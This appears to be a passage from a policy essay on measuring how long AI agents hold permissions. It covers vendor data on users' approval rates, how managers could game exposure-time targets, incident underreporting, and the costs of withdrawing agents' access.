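Data on how people grant access to agents come almost entirely from vendors. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that some people still monitor the agent when they approve its actions automatically. Anthropic has also reported that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. If people renew access without reading the request, a permission that expires after every task may be little safer than a permanent one.

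Agents often depend on long-lasting keys as well. In 2025, the security company Astrix examined more than 5,000 open-source connectors between AI agents and other software. It found that 53% relied on fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that supports temporary access. These figures describe the connectors' code, so they don't show how long companies keep the same key.

### When exposure time becomes a target

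From 2004, a time target required emergency departments in England to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they entered the building. Even with this manipulation, the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, according to a later estimate by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye.

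The simplest way to game an exposure-time measure for agents is to first revoke the permissions that are easiest to revoke. Suppose 900 agents can read calendars and cause one incident per million agent-hours, while 100 agents can make payments and cause one per 10,000 agent-hours. All of them hold their permissions around the clock for 30 days.

| Action | Fall in agent-hours | Fall in expected incidents |
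|---|---|---|
| Withdraw every calendar permission | 90% | 8% |
| Withdraw half the payment permissions | 5% | 46% |

A manager with a target for total hours would choose the first option. Old permissions may be left until last because they tend to be harder to remove. Closing the easy windows first makes sense if all the windows are equally dangerous, since it removes more exposure for the same work. A dashboard could discourage misuse of the target by reporting hours separately for each kind of permission, along with the age of the oldest permission.

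Reclassifying a hazard can be even easier than removing it. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the machine is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. An agency could gain extra time by wrongly labelling a machine as internal. The directive limits the opportunity to reclassify because CISA itself publishes the answers to the last three questions. Agencies must also let CISA scan their systems and must confirm every quarter which addresses are exposed. A company could similarly have its security team, rather than the team that runs the agents, decide how dangerous each permission is.

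A company can meet a target for shorter permissions by splitting them. If software renews a permission every hour, a day of continuous access becomes 24 one-hour permissions, and the average length falls by 96% with no change in agent-hours or risk. A company can meet a target for total permission-hours by merging narrow permissions into a broad one, just as it can lower a count of agents by merging agents.

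Agents can also do the same work in less time. If the agents in deployment A saved up their invoices and paid them in 20 minutes a day, agent-hours would fall by 99%. At the earlier rates of theft and payment error, expected incidents would fall by only 54%, from 2.64 to 1.22, because the agents would still make the same number of payments. Reporting payments per agent-hour alongside total agent-hours would show that the agents were doing the same work in fewer hours.

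The most harmful response to an exposure target would be to stop looking for hazards. Each flaw that AI finds adds to recorded exposure, even if the flaw has been in the software for ten years. A team judged by that total could improve its result by searching less. Targets should therefore exclude newly discovered hazards or credit the team for finding them.

### Whether incident counts are harder to game

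People manipulate counts too, mainly by not reporting incidents. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) asked 1,390 construction workers about their injuries and compared the answers with their employers' official logs. Workers had more than three times as many unreported injuries as reported ones. Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, while companies with a good one left out 47%. Ranking these companies by reported injuries could therefore have favored those with a poor safety climate.

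Incident counts are easier to falsify than exposure time, because a missing incident report may leave no trace. Agent-hours can come directly from access logs, so lowering the total means altering the logs, changing the agents' access or redefining what counts, and an auditor can look for all three. But exposure time is easier to reduce without reducing risk. As the calendar example shows, a manager can meet an exposure target honestly and still leave most of the danger in place. Publishing both measures makes some tricks harder, since a team that packs more payments into each hour would cut its exposure but not its errors.

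### What it costs to withdraw access

Installing updates quickly to shorten exposure can also cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers automatically crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Steve Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2002 that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after its release, because vendors often had to correct early versions. Waiting that long is now too slow for flaws that attackers use within a day, but it may still be reasonable for many others.

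Some systems can't stop for repairs. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) says that the usual advice to patch early and often is rarely feasible for industrial control systems, and recommends looking for documented workarounds instead. Cutting off an AI agent's access during a long task can cause a similar problem, since it might leave a customer charged for an order that was never placed.

If access is too hard to get, people find ways around the controls. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a Norwegian hospital records system in 2006 that let staff override its normal access limits in exceptional cases. Staff used the override routinely, and the logs were too large to check for misuse. A company that makes its payment agents request access for every task could end up with an override that is used just as routinely.

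Cutting deployment A's permission to 20 minutes a day prevents about 1.42 wrong payments a month, if the risk depends on hours. At an average loss of $5,000, that saves $7,100 a month. But the company now has to grant access 6,000 times a month, once a day for each of its 200 agents. If 1% of those grants fail, the change loses money when the 60 failures cost more than about $118 each. If the average loss were $500,000, that threshold would be about $11,800.
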